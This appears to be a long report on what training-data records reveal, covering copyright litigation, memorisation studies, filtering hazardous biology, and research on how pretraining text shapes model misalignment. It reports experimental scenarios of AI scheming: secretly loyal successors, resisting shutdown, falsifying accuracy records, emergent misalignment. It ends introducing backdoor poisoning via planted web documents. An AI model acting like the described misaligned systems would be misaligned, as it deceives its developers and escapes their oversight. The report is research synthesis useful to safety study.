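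Gemini's summary is poor evidence that Google trained on the article. So much of it is invented that it is probably not a memorised copy, and chatbots can also look up web pages while composing a reply. CEPA, a think tank, quotes the copyright researcher Paul Keller, who thinks it "highly improbable" that the summary came from training and much more likely that Gemini fetched the article from the web. Hong reported for Courthouse News that Google's lawyer conceded at the hearing that nobody can completely rule out memorisation in such systems, but said there was no evidence that this model had reproduced particular articles.

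The Hungarian court put four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, two of them about training. Before the judges decide, an independent adviser called an advocate general proposes an answer. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, published on 3 November, Szpunar (2026) advised the judges not to answer the training questions, under a heading that begins "Nothing supports the assumption" that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He also reasoned that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so the publishers' right would not apply even if Google had trained on the articles.

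Szpunar went on to address training anyway, but warned that some of his views on it were provisional. He thought that training involves copying protected works, but that the EU's exception for text and data mining generally permits this. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) states that the opinion does not bind the judges, who have only begun their deliberations. If they follow Szpunar, their judgment may address training only briefly. They could return to it later, since two more Hungarian cases about generative AI and copyright are pending, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026).

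Because the exception depends on lawful access and respect for opt-outs, a publisher who wants to object to training under Szpunar's reading needs to know whether a developer used its articles, when and how the developer got them, and whether it ignored an opt-out.

An EU training-data summary would have been of limited help to Like Company. Google did not have to publish one for the versions of Gemini in dispute, which date from 2023 and 2024, and even the current template might not have required it to name a small local news site. European claimants usually have to present some evidence before a court will order the other side to produce more, so a publisher with no evidence may never see the records that would show whether its articles were used in training.

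### Should the law presume use?

One proposed remedy is for courts to presume that the developer used the work unless the developer proves otherwise. The TRAIN Act in the US would create this presumption only if a developer ignored a subpoena, while proposals in Europe go further.

In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI. It calls for a presumption that a developer used a copyrighted work if the developer has not met its transparency duties. The resolution has no legal force, because only the European Commission can propose such a law. Under a bill that French senators introduced in December 2025, a court would presume use if any clue from the system's development, deployment or output made it plausible that the developer had used the work, even without a breach of those duties.

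Developers object that it is very hard to prove that a text is absent from trillions of tokens. A company might remove a novel and still have long extracts from it in reviews, or a pirated copy from a website it crawled. The Anthropic case gives this objection some support. Anthropic told the authors that it could not count all the copies it had made of their books, and Alsup noted that it may also have copied parts of them from book reviews and blog posts. But a developer can answer a claim without counting every copy, by searching for the particular text in its data, which the claimant has never seen. If the developer has kept the data, searching for exact or nearly exact copies is manageable.

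A second objection is that a developer might have to reveal trade secrets by disclosing its corpus to defend itself. Courts can already address this with supervised inspections like those OpenAI accepted. The objection that a presumption would encourage speculative lawsuits seems stronger to me against the French version, which depends on how readily judges accept a clue. A judge might take the dolphin summary, a chatbot's account of a local news story, as a sign of training, when the chatbot had more likely just looked the story up.

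A presumption would also settle only whether the developer used the work, which is less than many authors hope. The developer could still rely on fair use in the US or the data mining exception in the EU. The main benefit may be that a presumption, like the TRAIN Act, would give developers a reason to keep good records. A company can now gain from having a collection as badly documented as Books3.

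A legislature could also require disclosure to the rights holder alone. In another opinion in November, on a Belgian law about payments to publishers, Szpunar said that a country may require online services to give publishers the information they need to work out what they are owed. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) adds that the service need provide only what is necessary and that the publisher must keep it confidential. The case concerns services that reuse articles online, not model training, so it offers only a possible pattern for a law on training data.

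### What a safety regulator can use

Most of this evidence is of little direct use for safety. The experts looked for novels and newspaper articles because the claimants owned them. Nobody in these cases had a reason to search for virology papers or instructions for making explosives, or to check how well a filter had removed them. An expert who noticed such material normally could not tell a regulator, because protective orders limit the use of evidence to the lawsuit.

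Litigation also reveals training data late. Four years passed between Anthropic's download from LibGen and Alsup's ruling, and by then the company had released eight versions of Claude. An author can still collect damages for a book that a company copied in 2021, but a regulator that learned in 2025 what a 2021 corpus contained would be assessing models that few people still used.

The cases are more useful as evidence about records. All three companies' published descriptions of their training data omitted facts the companies knew, and OpenAI's did so in a table precise enough to look complete. A safety regulator has no reason to expect fuller answers about dangerous biology than authors got about books. It could ask for the kinds of evidence that were informative in court: the catalogue of everything the developer acquired, the mixtures it tested in research models, and an account of anything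 it deleted.

A regulator could also adopt Alsup's approach to missing evidence. Suppose a developer claims to have made a model safe by filtering hazardous material out of the corpus, but will not show the regulator what the filter removed. The regulator could treat the claim as unproven and require the developer to test the model as if the material were still there.

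## Which features of a corpus predict what a model will know?

A regulator who obtained the catalogues and test mixtures that surfaced in the copyright cases would still have to work out what they imply about the model. Researchers study this by training models on different versions of the same corpus and comparing the results. Their best-supported finding is that repeating a text in the corpus makes a model more likely to memorise it.

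### Repetition and memorisation

C4, Google's filtered web corpus, contained one 61-word passage about wedding designs more than 60,000 times, even though its makers had already removed duplicates. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, searched for identical runs of at least 50 tokens and for documents that mostly match, such as travel pages that differ only in the names of the airports. They then trained models of 1.5 billion parameters (weights) on data with and without the duplicates. When the model trained with duplicates wrote without a prompt, more than 1 per cent of its tokens belonged to passages copied from the training data. Removing the duplicates cut that rate about tenfold.

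Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured how memorization grows with repetition. They gave models from the GPT-Neo family the beginning of a passage from their training data and counted a success if the model produced exactly the next 50 tokens. Each doubling in the number of copies of a passage raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The success rate also rose with model size and prompt length. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33 per cent of the test passages from a 50-token prompt and 65 per cent from a 450-token one. Those passages over-represent repeated text, so the percentages do not apply to the whole corpus.

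Both studies relied on duplicates that happened to be in the data, and a passage that appears many times may also be easy to guess. To avoid this problem, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted book passages, made-up biographies and test questions into a corpus at random, up to 256 times each. They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For the same number of copies, models trained on the larger corpus showed weaker memorisation on nearly every test. The larger models memorised texts after fewer copies.

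Timing also mattered. In the smaller models, planted text that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while text confined to the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread over the whole run. A record that combines all the phases of training, as the EU summary does, doesn't show when text appeared.

The most useful figure for privacy is therefore the number of times a text appears in the training run, relative to the length of the run. In the invented corpus used earlier, the developer trained on 2 trillion tokens, passing over its books 10 times and its web text 1.3 times on average. Suppose a paragraph about someone's illness is in one of the books and on 30 web pages. It would appear about 50 times in the run, or 25 times per trillion tokens. In the Hubble experiments, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens, or 160 per trillion, were enough for an attacker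 who knew the rest of a biography to pick out a missing detail almost every time. The Hubble rate can't serve as a safe limit for a commercial model, which may be far larger and so memorise text after fewer copies.

A developer could not publish this figure for every paragraph, but it could publish how many passages the model saw once, up to ten times, up to a hundred times and so on, with separate counts for passages containing personal data. The count should include near-copies. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrased biographies and could still extract the personal details. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, describes evidence that models can piece together a memorised text from passages that only partly overlap.

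### Memorisation in current models

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, checked the output of three open models against their complete training data. When they prompted the models with everyday sentences, fewer than 1 per cent of the outputs contained 50 or more consecutive tokens from the corpus. Without a prompt, 41 per cent of Olmo 3's outputs contained a match of that length, although most of the long matches they inspected were coding exercises and other code.

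One of the other models, Comma, also reproduced passages that occur only once in its corpus. Its developers trained it on 2 trillion tokens from a corpus of about 464 billion, so the average passage was used about four times. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can reproduce a passage after training on it once. Counting copies in the stored data doesn't capture this repetition during training.

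Tests like these need long passages, because a model can often guess a short one it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared passages from Olmo 2's training data with similar Wikipedia passages the model had never seen. The model completed the last ten tokens of the unseen passages about 24 per cent as often as those of the training passages. At 50 tokens, Barmina and colleagues report rates of 0.02 per cent for unseen passages and 0.74 per cent for training passages, a much larger relative difference.

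Deployed commercial models can memorise whole books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* nearly verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3 and later models had memorised ten times as much of some books as the researchers' worst-case estimates. Models probably memorise famous books mainly because many copies and quotations of them are online. When Wei and colleagues planted passages from popular and obscure books equally often in training data, the models memorised them about equally well.

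An average memorisation rate is a poor guide to whether a model has memorised a particular text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training sequences, depending on the model, the data and the method of extraction. A privacy regulator would learn more from a count for the specific documents it is concerned about.

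### Age, quality and subject matter

Repetition affects general knowledge too. *FictionalQA* (2025), which introduces a dataset for studying memorisation, cites evidence that models do better on factual tests when the people and things in the questions appear more often in the training data.

In 2023, Shayne Longpre and colleagues published *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, an early attempt to measure the effects of broader choices about data. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on data that differed in age, filtering and sources. Models did worse on test material from a different period than their training data, and fine-tuning did not make up the difference. Filtering for quality raised scores on most tests even though it left less text to train on, but it also made toxic output more likely. Filtering out toxic text made such output rarer but made the models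 worse at recognising toxicity.

The dates of the documents in a corpus are easy to record and useful, because a model cannot learn from pretraining about an event that happened after the latest document was written. The effect of a quality filter is harder to predict. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that large models, if trained long enough, benefit from text that such filters would normally discard. The same filter could therefore help a small model but limit a large one.

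Lists of languages and subjects can also mislead, because models pick up knowledge from fragments. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2. OpenAI trained it on English documents that occasionally included a few words of French, and researchers could get some basic French out of it. A card that listed only English would have described the documents fairly, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that the model knew no French.

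### Removing a subject on purpose

If a model learns a subject from the documents that discuss it, a developer might prevent it from learning something dangerous by removing those documents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this with biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in a final phase with more scientific papers and instructions.

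The filter has two stages. The keyword stage flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on the subject. A classifier then reads the flagged documents and scores each on how likely it is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The filter removes documents that score above a threshold and returns the rest to the corpus. Building the filter and running both stages on all the data took 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the model.

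The team also tried the keyword stage alone, removing every document it flagged. This removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless. In a test on labelled documents, the keywords caught 98 per cent of those on the target subject, but only 44 per cent of the documents they flagged were on it. More than a third of the test documents were on the subject, a much higher share than expected in a web crawl, so false alarms probably made up a larger share of the flagged documents in the real corpus.

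To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but less sensitive biology. They first removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on either version.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in the final phase | Hazard questions, multiple choice | Hazard questions, options hidden | General ability |
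|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords only | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Keywords only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. They stayed well above chance on multiple choice, perhaps because they could still rule out unlikely answers. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense, and shows no consistent drop from filtering. Filtering by keywords alone throughout training lowered the average by about half a point.

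The team then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of papers on the subject to try to teach them the missing material. The models substantially resisted this training through 10,000 steps, while safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. One of these safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores on the hazard questions.

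This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. But 10,000 steps is not much training, and O'Brien and colleagues say that an attacker who could run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power, because the public datasets and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to create.

Filtering's main limit is that the models could still use the removed information when someone supplied it. The team wrote 1,000 new questions, and the filtered models did well on them when given the abstract of a paper containing each answer. An agent that can search the web may therefore find what its developer removed from the corpus, although the researchers point out that a person could often run the same search. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using supplied information, but no combination of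 defences survived an attack that both retrained the model and gave it the relevant text.

### Does filtering work on larger models?

O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their models answered about half of the original benchmark questions correctly, so the models were much weaker than commercial ones. Rathi and Radford looked for a trend with model size by training models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed either whole documents about medicine or only the medical tokens within them.

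Filtering became more effective as the models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained without medical tokens predicted medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only a thirtyfold cut in computing power. Both kinds of filtering left models close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

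Rathi, who works at Anthropic and Stanford, and Radford also cite Anthropic's *Enhancing model safety through pretraining data filtering* (2025), which found that removing documents suppressed abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Three sets of experiments therefore agree on the direction of the effect, but they don't establish what would happen in a frontier model. Rathi and Radford call for tests beyond 7 billion parameters and warn that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn from the few examples a filter misses.

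The experiments with classifier errors are more directly useful for writing a data card. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens, and deliberately adding even slightly more errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate for a mediocre classifier by lowering its threshold so that it removes more text, but the model then also learns less about other subjects.

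### What a card should state about filtering

Developers rarely publish any of these details. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, by what method or how they judged its success. *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by a developer in November 2026, is somewhat more specific. It lists personal data and sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" material as targets, and says that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms. Its section on filtering gives no threshold, error rate or share of data removed.

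*Deep Ignorance* shows why those figures matter. The researchers made two versions of the two-stage filter with different classifier thresholds, 0.0105 and 0.5. In the final phase of training, the stricter version removed 4.96 per cent of documents and the looser one 2.02 per cent. A developer could truthfully describe either version as "we filtered hazardous biology using keywords and a trained classifier".

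An outsider can learn little from the thresholds alone. Another classifier might remove almost everything at the same cut-off of 0.0105. Even with the invented log entry shown earlier, an evaluator could not tell how much hazardous text remained.

Suppose a corpus of 400 million documents includes 1 million about a dangerous subject, and two developers each remove 8 million documents, or 2 per cent. If one filter catches 98 per cent of the dangerous documents, 20,000 remain. If the other catches 80 per cent, 200,000 remain. The share removed is identical, and the second model has ten times as much material to learn from. A card therefore needs at least four items:

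| Item | In *Deep Ignorance*, for the keyword filter | Why an evaluator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Biology related to a public set of hazard questions | To know which subjects to test, and which the filter never covered |
| Rule and threshold | At least two of 6,178 terms | To repeat the filtering or compare it with a later version |
| Error rates | Caught 98% of target documents; 44% of flagged documents were on target | To estimate how much hazardous and harmless text the filter got wrong |
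| Share removed | 8.42% in pretraining; 9.36% in the final phase | To see how much of the corpus changed, and in which phase |

The reliability of a filter's measured error rates depends on the documents used to test it. O'Brien and colleagues started with a labelled collection made up almost entirely of scientific papers. They worried that a classifier trained on it would miss the same knowledge in a lecture or an exam, so they added rewritten versions and ordinary web pages to both the training and test sets. A developer should say which kinds of documents and which languages it tested, because a filter that works on English journal articles may do badly on Russian forum posts.

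The card should also give these figures separately for each training phase. Even if the developer carefully filtered the original crawl, a small collection of hazardous papers added late in training could plausibly have a large effect, as the mathematics dataset did in the Olmo 3 midtraining trial.

With this information, an evaluator could make a reasonable guess about which facts a model is unlikely to recall unaided. The guess would be weaker for a very large model, and it would not cover what the model can do with a search engine or how the model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but much less well for tendencies such as toxicity.

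## Which features of a corpus predict how a model will behave?

A model's abilities are distinct from its tendencies, which are what it usually does when it could do something else. Two models may be equally able to write a convincing fake invoice, but one refuses nearly every request to do so while the other always complies. Removing documents on a subject can limit a model's abilities, as the experiments with hazardous biology showed, but tendencies are harder to trace to particular documents. A web corpus contains honest and dishonest speakers, and a model learns to imitate both. Post-training then strongly influences which of them the finished assistant resembles.

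Some tendencies barely show until post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compared pretrained models from five families with their finished versions, using prompts with a cue that might sway the answer, such as a suggestion from the user. In four of the five families, the pretrained model changed its answer 0.2 to 4 per cent as often as the finished one. Its internal activity contained a weak trace of the bias, which post-training amplified three- to fivefold. But an evaluator with only a record of the pretraining data would have had little reason to expect the finished model to give in to its users.

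Other tendencies do respond to pretraining data. The best evidence comes from experiments on text about AI itself.

### Stories about AI

The web includes much writing about AI, from novels about murderous computers to research papers on how models might deceive their developers. A model presented as an AI assistant might imitate the AIs in that writing. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about as much text as the models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on.

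One model was trained on ordinary data. For a second, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, and other web text replaced the 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data that was lost. The remaining two were trained on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents imitated news articles, lectures, research papers and science fiction, and explained why the AI had not taken the other course.

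The team then measured misalignment, meaning a willingness to deceive people, seek power, resist shutdown and so on. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios based on books, articles and podcasts about AI safety, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the new model faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The misalignment score is the percentage of scenarios in which a model picks the bad action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt that include both orderings of the two actions. A model that picked at random would score 50 per cent, and so would one that always picked the first action listed.

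The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would spread. These are the scores before post-training:

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

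Adding good examples worked far better than removing discussion of AI, and the improvement carried over to the new situations. The bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. The model trained on ordinary data scored 45 per cent, which is close to chance and may reflect the lack of a settled tendency more than a learned habit of scheming. A score of 9 per cent is much harder to explain by the lack of a tendency.

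All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples picked the bad option 9 per cent of the time and the ordinary model 34 per cent. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25, although the comparison is inexact because the prompt had changed too. The good examples lowered the finished models' scores by 2 to 4 points on average across seven tests of ability.

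For this test, one line on a data card about the synthetic 1 per cent would have been more useful than a full list of sources for the other 99 per cent. It's less clear what the scores imply about deployed models. The scores show which of two written options a small model rates as more likely for an AI assistant, while a commercial agent may work for hours with tools and has usually had extensive reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues did not use. Their budget allowed only one training run per condition. The good examples also did not protect the models against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.

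Multiple-choice scores can also improve without a clear change in behavior. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, removed suspicious examples from an ordinary chat dataset before fine-tuning models on it. This reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions but had no clear effect in long simulated conversations.

### How much text does it take?

A regulator might hope to find a share of worrying text below which a corpus is safe, and *The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) seems to offer a figure. The researchers looked for harmful conduct during training itself, when a model writes code and the developer's computers run it. They took prompts that had openly instructed a model to do harm, such as falsifying its own accuracy records, and mixed them with ordinary documents. They copied some prompts word for word and rewrote others, for example as news about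 a fictional company. After training a model on the mixture, they gave it ordinary coding problems and told it only its invented name and the company's.

The model never wrote harmful code when planted documents made up 10 per cent of the mixture. It did write harmful code once the rewritten documents reached 30 per cent, and the score reached 100 per cent in three of the four scenarios.

But the whole mixture was 100 documents, so 10 and 30 per cent meant 10 and 30 documents. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, 30 per cent would be 3 billion documents about one fictional company. The experiment also only simulated pretraining, because it gave extra training to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant that Meta had already post-trained. That model was unusually susceptible. When Zhang and colleagues put background information of this kind directly in the prompt, it did something harmful in 74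 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. The experiment shows that a model can act on harmful background knowledge from earlier training with no reminder in the prompt, but it doesn't show that 10 per cent is safe. Tice and colleagues found that a share of 1 per cent moved a different measure by 36 points.

The share of misaligned examples in pretraining can affect a model's behaviour more on one task than on another. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used artificial pretraining data in which this share ranged from 32.5 to 100 per cent, then fine-tuned the models on a narrow set of bad answers. On the easiest task, misbehaviour spread to other subjects at a rate of 15 to 18 per cent regardless of the share. On the hardest, the rate rose from 7 to 15 per cent as the share increased.

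### Early text and late text

When a text appears in training also matters, but experiments have produced conflicting results about which stage matters most. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person comments to about a tenth of the documents in a corpus, in which an imagined assistant judges the text against a written list of values. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about half a per cent of the training text. One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on them throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining, and another only in the final phase. Both then had the same post-training as a model pretrained without comments.

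The team tested the models on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI finds fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep taking it. Comments from the start lowered the rate of risky choices by about 18 points compared with the ordinary model, while the same comments at the end brought no improvement. The late comments worked at least as well as the early ones at helping models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

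In a smaller version of the experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gain on the dilemmas was only about 2 points. From that result alone, a researcher would have concluded that the comments hardly mattered.

The gain on the dilemmas also depended on post-training. The values in the corpus showed up in the model's responses only when the post-training answers were written in the voice of the same imagined assistant, not when they were the standard answers from the source datasets. Two developers could therefore publish identical, accurate records of this corpus and release models with different tendencies.

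Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found a case where the last text a model trained on mattered most. They made six copies of a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters and trained each on another 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, about 1 per cent of the model's training up to then. One copy trained on ordinary web text and another on safety text, which consisted of harmful requests, unsafe draft replies, and critiques of those drafts. After identical fine-tuning on example conversations, the copies performed almost identically, and the safety copy refused harmful requests no more often than the web copy.

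The difference emerged only in the next stage. Training on pairs of better and worse answers, chosen for helpfulness, made every copy refuse less. The web copy's refusal rate fell by 32 points and the safety copy's by 24. Reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, lowered the web copy's rate by 17 points and the safety copy's by 6. The safety text had to come last, because most of its protection disappeared when the team trained on another 500 million tokens of web text afterward.

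The protection also shrank when the safety text was a smaller share of training, from about 9 points at 1 per cent to half a point at about 0.01 per cent. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests. Another copy, trained on essays and guidelines about how AI should behave, got no consistent protection, even though that text contained more explicit language of refusal than the safety text did. A reader of a data card could easily have predicted that the wrong text would protect the model. Lu and colleagues conclude that developers should report a model's final training data alongside its test scores.

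Tice and colleagues had also tried adding their good examples only in the last 1 per cent of training, with a tenth as much synthetic text. The misalignment score after post-training was 15.2 per cent, against 13.2 per cent when the examples were used throughout. This is hard to reconcile with the moral dilemma results, where late text had no effect. Late text may be enough to teach a model how to respond in situations like those it describes, while a model may need longer exposure to learn values that it applies in unfamiliar situations. The two teams used different texts, models and tests, so this explanation is a guess.

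*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some independent reason to take early data seriously. The study looked for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. In Olmo 3, these directions were present within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and researchers could still use them to steer the finished assistant. The study does not establish which features of the data shape them.

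### Why toxic text can lead to a less toxic model

If a developer publishes the share of toxic text in its corpus, that figure may be harder to interpret than it looks. Longpre and colleagues had already found that filtering out toxic text has mixed effects when Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked how it affects later attempts to make a model polite.

They trained models with 1 billion parameters on C4, the filtered web corpus, plus a growing amount of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The forum's share ran from zero to 25 per cent. An automatic rater then scored the models' output for toxicity from 0 to 100, and the team compared several ways of lowering the score. On one of their two sets of prompts, the results were:

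| Method | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. The model trained with forum text was more toxic than the other model before any intervention but less toxic after every intervention in the table, though only slightly after fine-tuning on example answers.

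The proposed explanation is that a model stores rare concepts less distinctly than common ones. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts share directions in its internal activity. In a toy model, Li and colleagues found that a rare pattern overlapped heavily with others, and that the overlap fell as the pattern became more common. If toxicity is rare in the corpus, its representation may overlap with those of unrelated ideas, so suppressing it damages them too. With more examples, the concept becomes more distinct and easier to suppress. Consistent with this, simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained on forum text.

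A regulator who ranked these two corpora by their share of toxic text would put the pretrained models in the right order but the finished models in the wrong order. Always favouring the more toxic corpus would also fail, because the benefit began to reverse beyond about 10 to 15 per cent. Stronger steering cut toxicity further but made the forum-text model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The models were small, and because the team held the amount of clean text constant, those with more forum posts also trained on more text overall.

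Results from 2026 suggest that the pattern may extend beyond rude language. Of Tice and colleagues' four models, the one trained on stories of badly behaved AI was the most misaligned before post-training. Afterwards it was less misaligned than the ordinary model, and they suggest the same explanation. But when they used such stories only late in training, some of the models stayed more misaligned after post-training. The same kind of document could therefore make the final model more or less misaligned, depending on when in training it is used.

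Removing harmful text did not reliably improve a model's values. Minder and colleagues trained one model without the documents that a classifier rated harmful, which held 5.5 per cent of the tokens. In the dilemmas, this model ranked learning and creativity highest, as the ordinary model did. The models whose training data included comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest, even though they had trained on all the harmful documents.

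In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) deliberately wrote documents full of AI misconduct. The documents said that an AI may give dangerous advice in a special mode with an invented name, but behaves normally outside it. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of this text, then fine-tuned it to give risky advice in that mode. Outside the mode, its broader misalignment was about 20 points lower than that of a model trained without the documents. Someone who knew only the number of documents about dangerous AI would have predicted higher misalignment.

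However, the result did not hold reliably in models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family, and prompts that resembled the special mode could bring the bad behaviour back. A simpler method, an instruction during fine-tuning that openly asked for harmful advice, worked at least as well. The failure at other sizes matters when reading a data record because most evidence on tendencies comes from models far smaller than commercial ones.

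The table sets out the main effects, with shares of the training text unless it states otherwise.

| Feature of the data | Outcome | Direction | Model size (parameters) | Does it survive post-training? | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories of well-behaved AI, 1% | Misaligned choices | Fewer | 6.9 billion | Yes, but weaker | Tice and colleagues |
| Stories of badly behaved AI, 1%, throughout | Misaligned choices | Slightly more | 6.9 billion | No, it reverses | Tice and colleagues |
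| Comments on values from the start, 0.5% | Risky choices in dilemmas | Fewer | 3 billion | Only if post-training matches | Minder and colleagues |
| Safety text in the last 1% | Loss of refusals in later training | Smaller | 1 billion | It appears only in later stages | Lu and colleagues |
| Toxic forum posts, 10% | Toxic output | More | 1 billion | No, it reverses | Li and colleagues |
| Planted harmful background, 30% of 100 documents | Harmful code | More | 8 billion | It appears in later reinforcement learning | Zhang and colleagues |

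### Forecasting behaviour from data

A careful reader of the training data may be able to predict model behavior that simple measures, such as the share of toxic text, fail to predict. Chen and colleagues tested this for fine-tuning. They wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset would make a particular failure, such as deception or sycophancy, significantly more common. The questions covered 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, and the researchers trained the models to find the answers.

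The forecasters were leading AI models, each given a description of the model and the failure, along with 100 examples from the dataset. Their score, AUROC, is the probability that a forecaster rates a case where the failure increased as riskier than one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The forecasters scored between 0.48 and 0.65, so some were no better than guessing.

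A more elaborate system, which reached 0.80, uses an AI agent to search the dataset and report on any corrupting patterns. Another step scores how strongly the data push towards the failure in question and towards misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical model then combines those scores with how often the failure appeared in earlier experiments and how often the model already shows it. Most of the predictive power came from the score for misbehaviour in general. Someone worried about deception would therefore do better to look for any strong corrupting pattern than to search only for examples of deception.

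This is encouraging for data records, and Chen and colleagues suggest that forecasting would suit a system in which developers publish their training data but not their weights. However, a score of 0.80 still leaves plenty of mistakes. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), even a model's internal activity before fine-tuning explained only 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in its alignment scores afterwards. Some traits can also pass from one model to another through data that look innocuous, so a person reading the data would find nothing to report.

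Pretraining is a harder case, and Chen and colleagues leave it to future work. Their agent could search a complete dataset of 1,000 examples and typically read 100 to 200 of them. A web corpus like Olmo 3's has billions of documents, and an evaluator with only a typical data card could not read any of them.

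## Which risks leave little trace in a description of the data?

Even an evaluator who could read an entire corpus would miss some of the ways it might affect a model. A few hundred planted documents can go unnoticed among billions, and some training data influence a model through patterns that no reader can see. Other risks come from small datasets used after pretraining, or from decisions about rewards and tools that involve no documents. Outsiders would learn very little about any of these risks from even a truthful record of the pretraining data.

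### A few hundred documents

Anyone can put up a web page, and a crawler may collect it. An attacker could plant text this way to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus. On that assumption, larger models are harder to attack, because they are trained on larger corpora and the attacker has to plant more text.

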